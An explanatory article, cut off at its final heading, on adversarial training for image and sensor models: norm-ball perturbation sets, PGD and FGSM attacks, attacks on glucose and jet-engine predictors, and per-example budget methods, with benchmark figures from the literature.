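# Choosing perturbation sets for adversarial training beyond fixed norm-ball budgets

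## How adversarial training uses a perturbation set

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not cause large errors in the output. For each training example, an algorithm searches for an altered version on which the current model does badly, and training then uses that version. The search needs a limit because an unlimited change could turn any input into any other. That limit is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the search may use. Someone has to choose this set before training starts, and the usual choice is a small numerical budget that applies equally to every feature of every example.

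An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. The best-known case, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each number encoding the photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. People could see no change, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon.

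Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked models that estimate how long a jet engine can run before it fails. They used a NASA dataset with 21 sensors per engine, of which 14 vary. From the unaltered readings of engine 4, a convolutional network predicted 132 hours of remaining life. Mode and Hoque then changed the readings, which were rescaled to a common range, by at most 0.3. The prediction fell to 97 hours under a one-step attack and to 78 hours under an iterated one. An operator who trusted those figures would service the engine too early, and an error in the other direction could leave a failing engine in use.

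### The training objective

A training set holds $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and its correct output $y_i$. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model's output for $x$ is when the correct output is $y$. Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average *worst* loss:

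$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the perturbation set of the $i$-th example, and $x'$ is any altered version of the example in that set. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The correct output $y_i$ is the same for every $x'$, which assumes that no change within the set would alter the right answer.

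In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this min-max problem the standard description of the method and traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The formulation is appealing because, if the inner maximum is small for an example, no allowed change to that example produces a large loss. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$. The formula allows any choice of $S$, but Mądry and colleagues used a simple shape in their experiments and called richer notions of similarity between images an important direction for later work.

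### Norm balls and the meaning of 8/255

The simple shape is a norm ball. A norm expresses the size of a change as one number, and the ball contains every change whose size is at most a fixed budget $\epsilon$. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$S_\infty(x) = \{x' : \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon\}, \qquad S_2(x) = \Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2} \le \epsilon\Big\}$$

The index $j$ runs over the features of the input. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball, each feature can change by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. In the $\ell_2$ ball, the features share a single limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change.

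An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, every colour value can rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs, has 3,072 such values per image. Changing all of them by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 that researchers also use on CIFAR-10. But that $\ell_2$ ball includes changes of half the full range to a single value, which are outside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. Neither ball contains the other, so resistance to perturbations in one does not imply resistance to those in the other.

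Goodfellow and colleagues justified the $\ell_\infty$ ball by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to them. A budget of 8/255 is eight times larger and has to be justified differently, on the grounds that people still see the same picture.

### One training step

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, describe it as the de facto standard for adversarial training and give the common settings for images as a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 each. For each example in a batch, PGD works as follows.

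1. **Start.** Pick a random point $x^0$ inside $S(x)$.
2. **Gradient.** Compute how the loss changes with each input feature at the current point $x^t$, holding the model's parameters fixed.
3. **Step.** Move every feature by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. **Projection.** If the result lies outside $S(x)$, replace it with the nearest point inside.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat a set number of times. In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

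$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Suppose one colour value is 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the ball permits anything from 92 to 108. The random start puts the value at 105, where the gradient is positive, so raising it raises the loss. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which is outside the ball, so the projection returns it to 108. Projection onto an $\ell_\infty$ ball just clips each feature to its permitted range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that images need a second clip, because pixel values below 0 or above 255 are invalid.

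Finally, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the attacked inputs and takes an ordinary training step. This step may not lower the min-max objective, because the worst point moves whenever $\theta$ does. Mądry and colleagues justify it using Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a valid descent direction for smooth functions. Neither condition quite holds here, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

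A one-step search came first. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues skips the random start and takes a single step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

For a linear model, this attack finds the exact worst point in the $\ell_\infty$ ball. If the model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of features even though no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$, which is why tiny changes can cause large errors. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

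For deep networks, one step is a weaker search. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to the narrow family of examples that FGSM produces and gains no resistance to PGD. The problem persists in newer fast methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained at a budget of 12/255 that kept 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images but had 0.00% under a strong attack.

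### When the model predicts a number

Many sensor models output a quantity, such as a glucose level or the remaining life of an engine. The objective keeps its shape, with squared error as the loss and $f_\theta(x')$ as the model's prediction:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \big(y_i - f_\theta(x')\big)^2$$

For a linear model with weights $\beta$ the inner maximum has an exact answer, which *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses as its starting point. Over an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the worst squared error on example $i$ is

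$$\big(|y_i - x_i^\top \beta| + \epsilon \|\beta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

A change $\delta$ moves the prediction by $\delta^\top\beta$, and the largest movement within the ball is $\epsilon\|\beta\|_q$. The attacker picks the sign that adds to the existing error. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, $\|\beta\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 5 and the model's error on an example is 2, a budget of 0.1 raises the worst-case error to 2.5. Training against the ball therefore penalises large weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that the problem has the same solution as a form of robust regression that assumes bounded errors in the measured inputs.

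An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, so researchers can count successes. Regression has no such natural threshold, because almost any change to the input shifts the output. Researchers instead report the error under attack, which depends heavily on both the budget and the search for a perturbation. In Mode and Hoque's study, a recurrent network had a root mean square error of 5.77 on clean data. At a budget of 1.2, the error was 32.63 under FGSM and 53.67 under the iterated attack.

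### What a robust score means

Clean accuracy, or clean error for regression, is performance on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy, or robust error, is performance on the worst inputs that a stated attack finds in a stated perturbation set. Both the set and the attack are based on a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change.

Small differences in the threat model change the perturbation set. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, consider an attacker who wants a diabetes app to recommend too much insulin. This attacker can alter the glucose monitor's readings over Bluetooth, and can read but not alter the patient's other data. *ROAST* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter one or more vital signs, so its perturbation set has more free dimensions for much the same device. The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters.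 Mode and Hoque computed iterated attacks against their convolutional network and fed the results to their recurrent network. The recurrent network's error still rose from 5.77 to 24.12, even though the attack never used its parameters.

A robustness score can't be interpreted without knowing which perturbation set was used. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The choice of norm can also hide failures, so the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) runs attacks under three norms at several budgets each.

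The choice of attack affects measured robustness as much as the choice of perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, with both attacks limited to the same ball. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists their model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks.

Later models have surpassed that 2017 result. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 on the RobustBench leaderboard had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. An ordinary network on the same list had 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was only 42.66%. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the CIFAR-10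 models at 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but RobustBench ranks it second because another attack reduced that figure to 73.10%.

Corrections of this kind can only lower robust accuracy, because a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and a better search may find something. Another entry on the leaderboard dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% when researchers searched harder. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. A certificate proves that no point in the perturbation set changes the output by more than a stated amount, so it gives a lower limit that holds against any future attack. For one small network, RobustBench reports 32.64% under attack and 32.24% with proof, so the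 true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. This comes with a large loss of clean accuracy, which is 44.73% for that network.

### Why the norm ball became standard

PGD projects after every step, for every example, in every pass through the data, so the projection has to be fast. Projecting onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball takes one clip per feature. Projecting onto the $\ell_2$ ball takes one rescaling, which shrinks the change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. A set defined by equations between sensor readings may require solving a small optimisation problem at each projection.

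Norm balls also make results comparable, since a norm and a radius describe the whole set. Bunzel could compare 186 models because they all belong to four leaderboard tracks, each with one fixed ball. Such conventions last for years. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the same values Mądry and colleagues chose seven years earlier.

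Norm balls also make robustness easier to prove. For a linear model, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction by more than $\epsilon\|\beta\|_q$, so that term is already a certificate. For a deep network, a verifier can propagate lower and upper bounds on each feature layer by layer, and an $\ell_\infty$ ball gives the input bounds directly.

These reasons all concern computation and bookkeeping, and they hold whether or not the ball resembles anything an attacker could do. Mode and Hoque took both the methods and the single budget from computer vision, and applied a budget of 0.3 to all fourteen engine sensors. They chose that value to keep the altered readings inconspicuous, and wrote that such attacks "often" stay within the sensors' limits, whereas a set that enforces those limits would keep every attack within them.

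## Where a uniform norm ball misdescribes the danger

Choosing a perturbation set means deciding, for each altered input, whether the change could occur and whether the correct answer would stay the same. Adversarial training assumes both are true of every input in the set. With a norm ball, both decisions depend on one number, the budget $\epsilon$, and sometimes no value of $\epsilon$ is right for either.

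### Impossible inputs inside the ball, possible ones outside

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a model that predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. As in the diabetes threat model described earlier, the attacker falsifies glucose readings so that an app recommends too much insulin. After a meal, the false readings range from 180 to 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset.

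No ball around the true reading matches that range. Suppose the true reading is 70 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. A budget of 10 allows plausible readings from 60 to 80 but excludes every reading this attacker wants to send. A budget of 429 reaches 499 but also extends down to −359. Clipping at zero removes the negative values but still leaves readings near zero that serve no purpose in this attack.

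With several sensors, the $\ell_\infty$ ball also contains impossible combinations, because each feature can move independently. The attacker in *ROAST* can read a patient's other data and uses it to keep a false heart rate consistent with blood pressure. The ball allows heart rate to rise to its upper limit while blood pressure falls to its lower limit. The ball also applies the same budget to features with very different scales.

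Images have the same problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that people barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift is a large change in any of the usual norms. Wong and Kolter (2020) add changes in lighting, weather and viewing angle. They propose two criteria for a good perturbation set: it should contain a close approximation of every real variation that people have observed, and its members should be realistic on average. The second criterion is needed because the set of all possible inputs trivially meets the first. Both criteria address whether a change could occur, so a set can meet them and still contain inputs whose correct label has changed.

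Deciding what is realistic is difficult too. *ROAST* applied two standard outlier rules to unaltered data from 12 people with diabetes. On average, one rule flagged 11.94% of a patient's data and the other flagged 3.22%. Some flagged values may be sensor errors, but others may be genuine and medically important. A perturbation set restricted to typical values would therefore exclude some real patient states.

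### Corrupted measurements and real changes of state

Whether the correct answer stays the same depends on what caused the change. Let $s$ be the patient's actual condition, $m(s)$ the readings it produces and $g(s)$ the patient's future glucose, which the model has to predict. A false reading and a real rise in glucose can then give the model the same input $x'$ with different correct outputs:

$$\text{corrupted measurement: } x' = m(s) + \delta, \quad y' = g(s)$$

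$$\text{change of state: } x' = m(s'), \quad y' = g(s')$$

An attacker who alters the reading doesn't change the glucose in the patient's blood, so the original label still holds. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore measured their model's error under attack against the actual glucose. The same reasoning applies to faults that occur without an attacker. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall of glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings, which left patients with undetected high glucose for days. The reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

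An attacker can also change the patient's actual glucose. *GlucOS* (2024), a system for automated insulin delivery, has a threat model that excludes tampering with the sensor but includes someone who serves the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, for example in a restaurant. The sensor then correctly reports the rise in glucose. Because the attack also changes the patient's future glucose, a training example for it needs a new label.

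Suppose a patient's glucose reading is 90 mg/dL and their glucose will be 95 half an hour later. An attacker changes the reading to 190. The right prediction is still 95, and a model might infer it from earlier readings, meals and insulin doses. Another patient's glucose really is 190 and will be 200 half an hour later. If the other inputs do not distinguish the two cases and both are equally common in training, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 147.5, which is 52.5 too high for the first patient and too low for the second by the same amount.

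Adversarial training with a wide ball pushes a model towards this compromise. In a linear model, the penalty on large weights can shrink the weight on the glucose reading, which weakens the response to both real and false rises. If the training set includes real changes of state but keeps the old labels, the model learns to ignore events it should report. Relabelling a corrupted reading as though it were true is the opposite mistake, because it trains the model to treat an attacker's false readings as real.

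The original label stays correct only if the false reading doesn't affect treatment. Bird and colleagues built a test rig in which pumps mix a glucose solution to match a simulated patient, a commercial sensor measures it, and an insulin controller responds to the readings. When they replaced the readings with higher values, the average gap between sensor and true glucose grew from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the controller recommended more insulin. The extra insulin would lower the patient's real glucose. A recorded dataset contains only the glucose that followed the doses actually given, so an error computed from it leaves out this harm.

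### When the ball is large enough to change the answer

In image recognition, an image shows a 3 if people see a 3, so a large enough change to its pixels can change the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether this happens inside the norm balls that researchers use. The familiar adversarial example, which they call sensitivity-based, changes the model's prediction but not the correct label. They call an example invariance-based if the correct label changes while the model's prediction stays the same.

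For an input $x$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. If the training budget is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains an input whose correct label has changed, and adversarial training teaches the model to give it the old label. A smaller budget avoids this error but can leave out larger changes that keep the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance measure, which would solve the problem, is as hard as the original task. Under such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label, so a classifier could store one example per class and copy the label of the nearest.

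They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to large budgets. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a training image of a different digit and rotated, shifted and resized it to line up with the test digit. The program then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the aligned image, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version changed only a few pixels, about 26 on average in the successful cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kinds of limit.

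Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of people gave it the same new label. Everyone agreed on about 98% of the unaltered digits.

| How the digits were altered | Share with a new label according to people |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, by program | 55% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
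| Each pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the digits that people had relabelled. An ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the program's images at 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none of them. Both were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. The percentages come from few images, but the robust models did worse than the ordinary network under every attack.

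One model was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but this certificate did not help. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer everywhere in the ball, and people no longer see that digit in many of the images.

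The excess invariance also extends beyond the training budget. Networks trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on invariance-based examples of size 0.3 and above, and even training at budgets below 0.1 had some of this effect. Robustness, by contrast, largely ended at the edge of the ball for a network trained at 0.3, which had 92% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

A model can ignore real differences and still score well on the test set because the test set rarely contains inputs that would reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classification task that has two features. The first, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the correct label. The second, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up training data. With a budget of 0.99, an attacker can flip the sign of the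 first feature but not the second, so adversarial training favours the second. The resulting model ignores the feature that defines the label, yet scores almost perfectly on the dataset with or without an attack. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, since it helps to identify 8s and survives large perturbations.

Randomly rotating and shifting the training images brought the models closer to human judgement, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. The MNIST budgets are far larger than the 8/255 common for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. These examples cast doubt on robust accuracy at 32/255, where some answers counted as errors may be correct, but they do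 not show that labels change at 8/255.

### Rules based on what attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues object to the ball for a different reason: even when the labels hold, few attackers have any reason to stay inside it. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and can change it only within a small ball. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change to be undetectable and found no compelling case. They classify attackers by what limits them in practice:

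| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce an input that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise to pass a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Deliver some kind of content | Sending spam, or malware that still works |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone |

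The glucose attack fits the third row because the false readings must pass as real but need not be close to the true values.

Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind. Malware authors likewise have no reason to make small changes to a random existing program when they can write any code that achieves their goal.

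An attacker may not need to perturb inputs at all, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier.

Enlarging the ball is not a good way to cover these other options. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust model to 0% by altering only the background pixels of MNIST images, which left the digits readable. The changes were so large that a ball wide enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. A perturbation set for this attack has to specify which pixels can change.

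### The ball as a simplified test

The main reply is that the norm ball was never meant to describe real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM. They say that paper offered the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. A small ball around a labelled image provides many new test inputs whose labels are already known. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that research on small perturbations can reveal basic facts about neural networks that later prove useful for security. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the best solutions mostly optimise the test score directly and do not seem to carry over to other attacks.

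This reply is a good defence of using the ball in research. Researchers can use it to compare two attack algorithms, study why networks make mistakes or check whether a proof method works, because none of these depends on how a real attacker behaves. But the budget must be small enough that perturbations don't change the correct label. In the MNIST experiments at 0.4, the labels used for scoring were often wrong, so a high score was no longer evidence of a good model, even for research purposes.

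The reply does not support a claim that a deployed system is secure, or the use of a budget copied from image research for a glucose monitor or a jet engine. Both depend on what an attacker or a fault can do to the readings and how often it happens. In a passage where he departs from his co-authors, Goodfellow argues that this frequency matters and that designers should weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack by approximating the conditions of actual use. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one robust image model was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers using the stated ball were present at least 7.1% of the time.

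## Giving each training example its own budget

The smallest change that alters an input's correct label varies between examples. An ambiguous photograph of a bird may be only a few levels per pixel away from an image of a deer, while a clear photograph of a deer can change much more and still show a deer. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, found both cases in CIFAR-10 and concluded that the usual budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

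*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the effect of an oversized budget on two classes of points that a straight line separates with a gap of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a budget of 4, no line can satisfy every point, so training fits only some of them and puts the line in the wrong place. A large budget can also reduce robustness on test images when the model fits its training data. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) resisted attacks of size 0.01 on 99.16% of training images but only 66.04% of test images, compared with 69.79% of test images after training with a budget of 0.01.

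*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains the problem using the margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an example. If the budget is smaller than the margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger, training lowers the loss at points already beyond the decision boundary, and the boundary can meanwhile move closer to the example. Training on CIFAR-10 at a fixed budget of 24/255 gave about 10% accuracy even on clean images, no better than guessing. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 58.36%.

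### Replacing ε with εᵢ

The training objective needs only one change, a budget with an index:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x' - x_i\| \le \epsilon_i} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Ideally, each example's budget $\epsilon_i$ would be as large as possible without the ball containing an input from another class. Nobody knows that distance in advance, so the algorithms use the distance to the current model's decision boundary instead. They attack each example during training and adjust its budget according to the result. An attack can succeed at a small budget because the image is ambiguous or because the model has not yet learned to classify it well, and the algorithms treat both cases alike.

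### Four algorithms from 2018 to 2020

Ding and colleagues' max-margin training sets each example's budget equal to its margin. For each correctly classified example, PGD finds an attack direction, and a search along it then locates the point where the prediction changes. Training on that point pushes the boundary outwards, until the margin reaches a cap $d_{\max}$. Misclassified examples are left unperturbed. The loss also includes the clean version of every example, because without it the loss became so flat around each input that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

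On CIFAR-10, max-margin training with a cap of 12/255 had 88.59% clean accuracy and 43.42% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.14% and 46.47% for training at a fixed 8/255. Raising the cap to 32/255 gave 84.36% clean accuracy and 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255. The larger cap had a bigger advantage at 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 18.91%, compared with 12.33% for training at a fixed 8/255. Training at a fixed 16/255 had 22.73% robust accuracy at 16/255, but only 68.86% clean accuracy.

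Balaji and colleagues' instance-adaptive training stores a budget for each image and adjusts it once per pass through the training data. Suppose an image's budget is 8 levels out of 255. The algorithm attacks the image at 9.9 levels, and if the attack fails, the target becomes 9.9. If the attack succeeds at 9.9 but fails at 8, the target is 8. If it succeeds at both, the target is 6.1. The stored budget then moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 8.19, 8 or 7.81. The average budget settled at about 11 levels.

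On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90% and robust accuracy fell from 19.91% to 17.11%. A larger network improved on both measures on CIFAR-10 but became more vulnerable to attacks computed on a separately trained copy.

Cheng and colleagues' customised adversarial training starts every budget at zero. Each time an example comes up, the algorithm attacks it with a slightly larger budget, and keeps the increase only if the attack fails. Budgets therefore never fall, and a cap limits how far they can rise. The method also softens the labels. An example pushed right up to the boundary between two classes should get a probability near one half for each, so the target becomes

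$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\, u_i$$

where $y_i$ puts all the probability on the correct class, $u_i$ is a random set of class probabilities and $c$ controls the amount of softening. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies the same scheme to networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data.

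Cheng and colleagues reported 93.48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where the best earlier method reached 58.6%. The 73% figure is probably too high. It almost equals the score of the 2026 RobustBench leader described earlier, which was trained on far more images and tested against a stronger set of attacks. Cheng and colleagues also note that softened labels tend to help more against PGD than against the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, under which their model scored 71%. The varying budgets also do not explain all of the improvement, since they did not work well without the softened labels.

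*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same ball for every example but stops the attack early. Once PGD finds a misclassified version of an example, it takes at most $\tau$ more steps. With $\tau = 0$ and steps of 2/255, an image that the model misclassifies after one step changes by only 2/255, while an image that the model keeps classifying correctly can change by up to the ball's full radius. The distance the attack covers acts as a per-example budget, which grows during training because a stronger model takes more steps to fool.

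Zhang and colleagues worry that full-length attacks push examples deep into the other class's region. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations of the two classes overlapped heavily after the full 20 steps of PGD but stayed mostly apart when the attacks were stopped early. They report that early stopping gives higher clean accuracy and competitive robust accuracy, and takes less computation because many attacks end after a few steps.

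### Disagreement about hard examples

Researchers still disagree about what to do with examples near the decision boundary. Some methods reduce their budgets, while others give them more weight in the loss. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares a trained network's raw outputs before and after an attack. On average, the outputs changed less for examples where the attack succeeded than for examples where it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network has already learned to keep its outputs stable on the examples where attacks succeed, and that the attacks succeed because the boundary is too close to those examples.

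In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) picked out CIFAR-10 training images that the model classified correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Reducing these images' budgets from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or to zero, barely changed the model's overall robust accuracy, and the 0.8/255 budget improved clean accuracy. The same reduction for the remaining images badly damaged robustness.

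Their final method therefore uses one small, fixed budget for all near-boundary images. Together with a new term in the loss, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. These gains are much smaller than the earlier papers claimed. Wang and colleagues also list max-margin training at 37.20% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.89% for ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights. They took most of the figures in that comparison from separate papers, so the gap is only a rough guide.

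### Drawing the budget at random

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, vary the budget without measuring how hard each example is. Each time an example comes up in training, they draw a budget at random from a list that includes zero:

$$\epsilon = 0 \text{ with probability } p = \frac{M}{M+N}, \qquad \text{otherwise one of } \epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N \text{ with equal probability}$$

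The parameter $M$ controls how often examples are left clean. Hou and Liu used four non-zero budgets (1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), so $M = 1$ leaves 20% of the draws unaltered and $M = 3$ leaves about 43%. Each example gets the whole range of budgets over the course of training, so none has a permanently small one.

Their model, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN), also takes the budget as an input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. This increases the parameter count by 4.6%. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks under 20-step PGD, with $M = 3$ for the TCN.

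| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |
| Uniformly drawn budgets, no budget input | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 |
| TCN, budget input always 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| TCN, budget input matches the attack | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |

The last row, Hou and Liu's headline result, requires the defender to know the size of the attack before making a prediction. A defender who enters an attack size of zero gets 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy at 8/255. The second-to-last row more fairly describes a system facing an unknown attacker, and it still beats the fixed budget at every level under PGD.

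That advantage does not hold against stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the TCN has 25.28% robust accuracy and the fixed-budget network has 31.29%. In a larger network the gap is wider, at 24.47% against 37.51%. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that the TCN matches or beats the best fixed-budget model at every budget under all three attacks they tried. Their fixed-budget baseline is also weak, since Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 46.74% on the same test with ordinary adversarial training.

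The clean bias had mixed effects. In the ResNet-18, raising $M$ from 1 to 3 improved clean accuracy from 92.08% to 93.85% and robust accuracy at 8/255 under PGD from 43.45% to 45.16%. In the larger network, raising $M$ from 1 to 4 improved clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 94.91%, but reduced robust accuracy from 48.27% to 43.71%.

### Whether hard examples lose their protection

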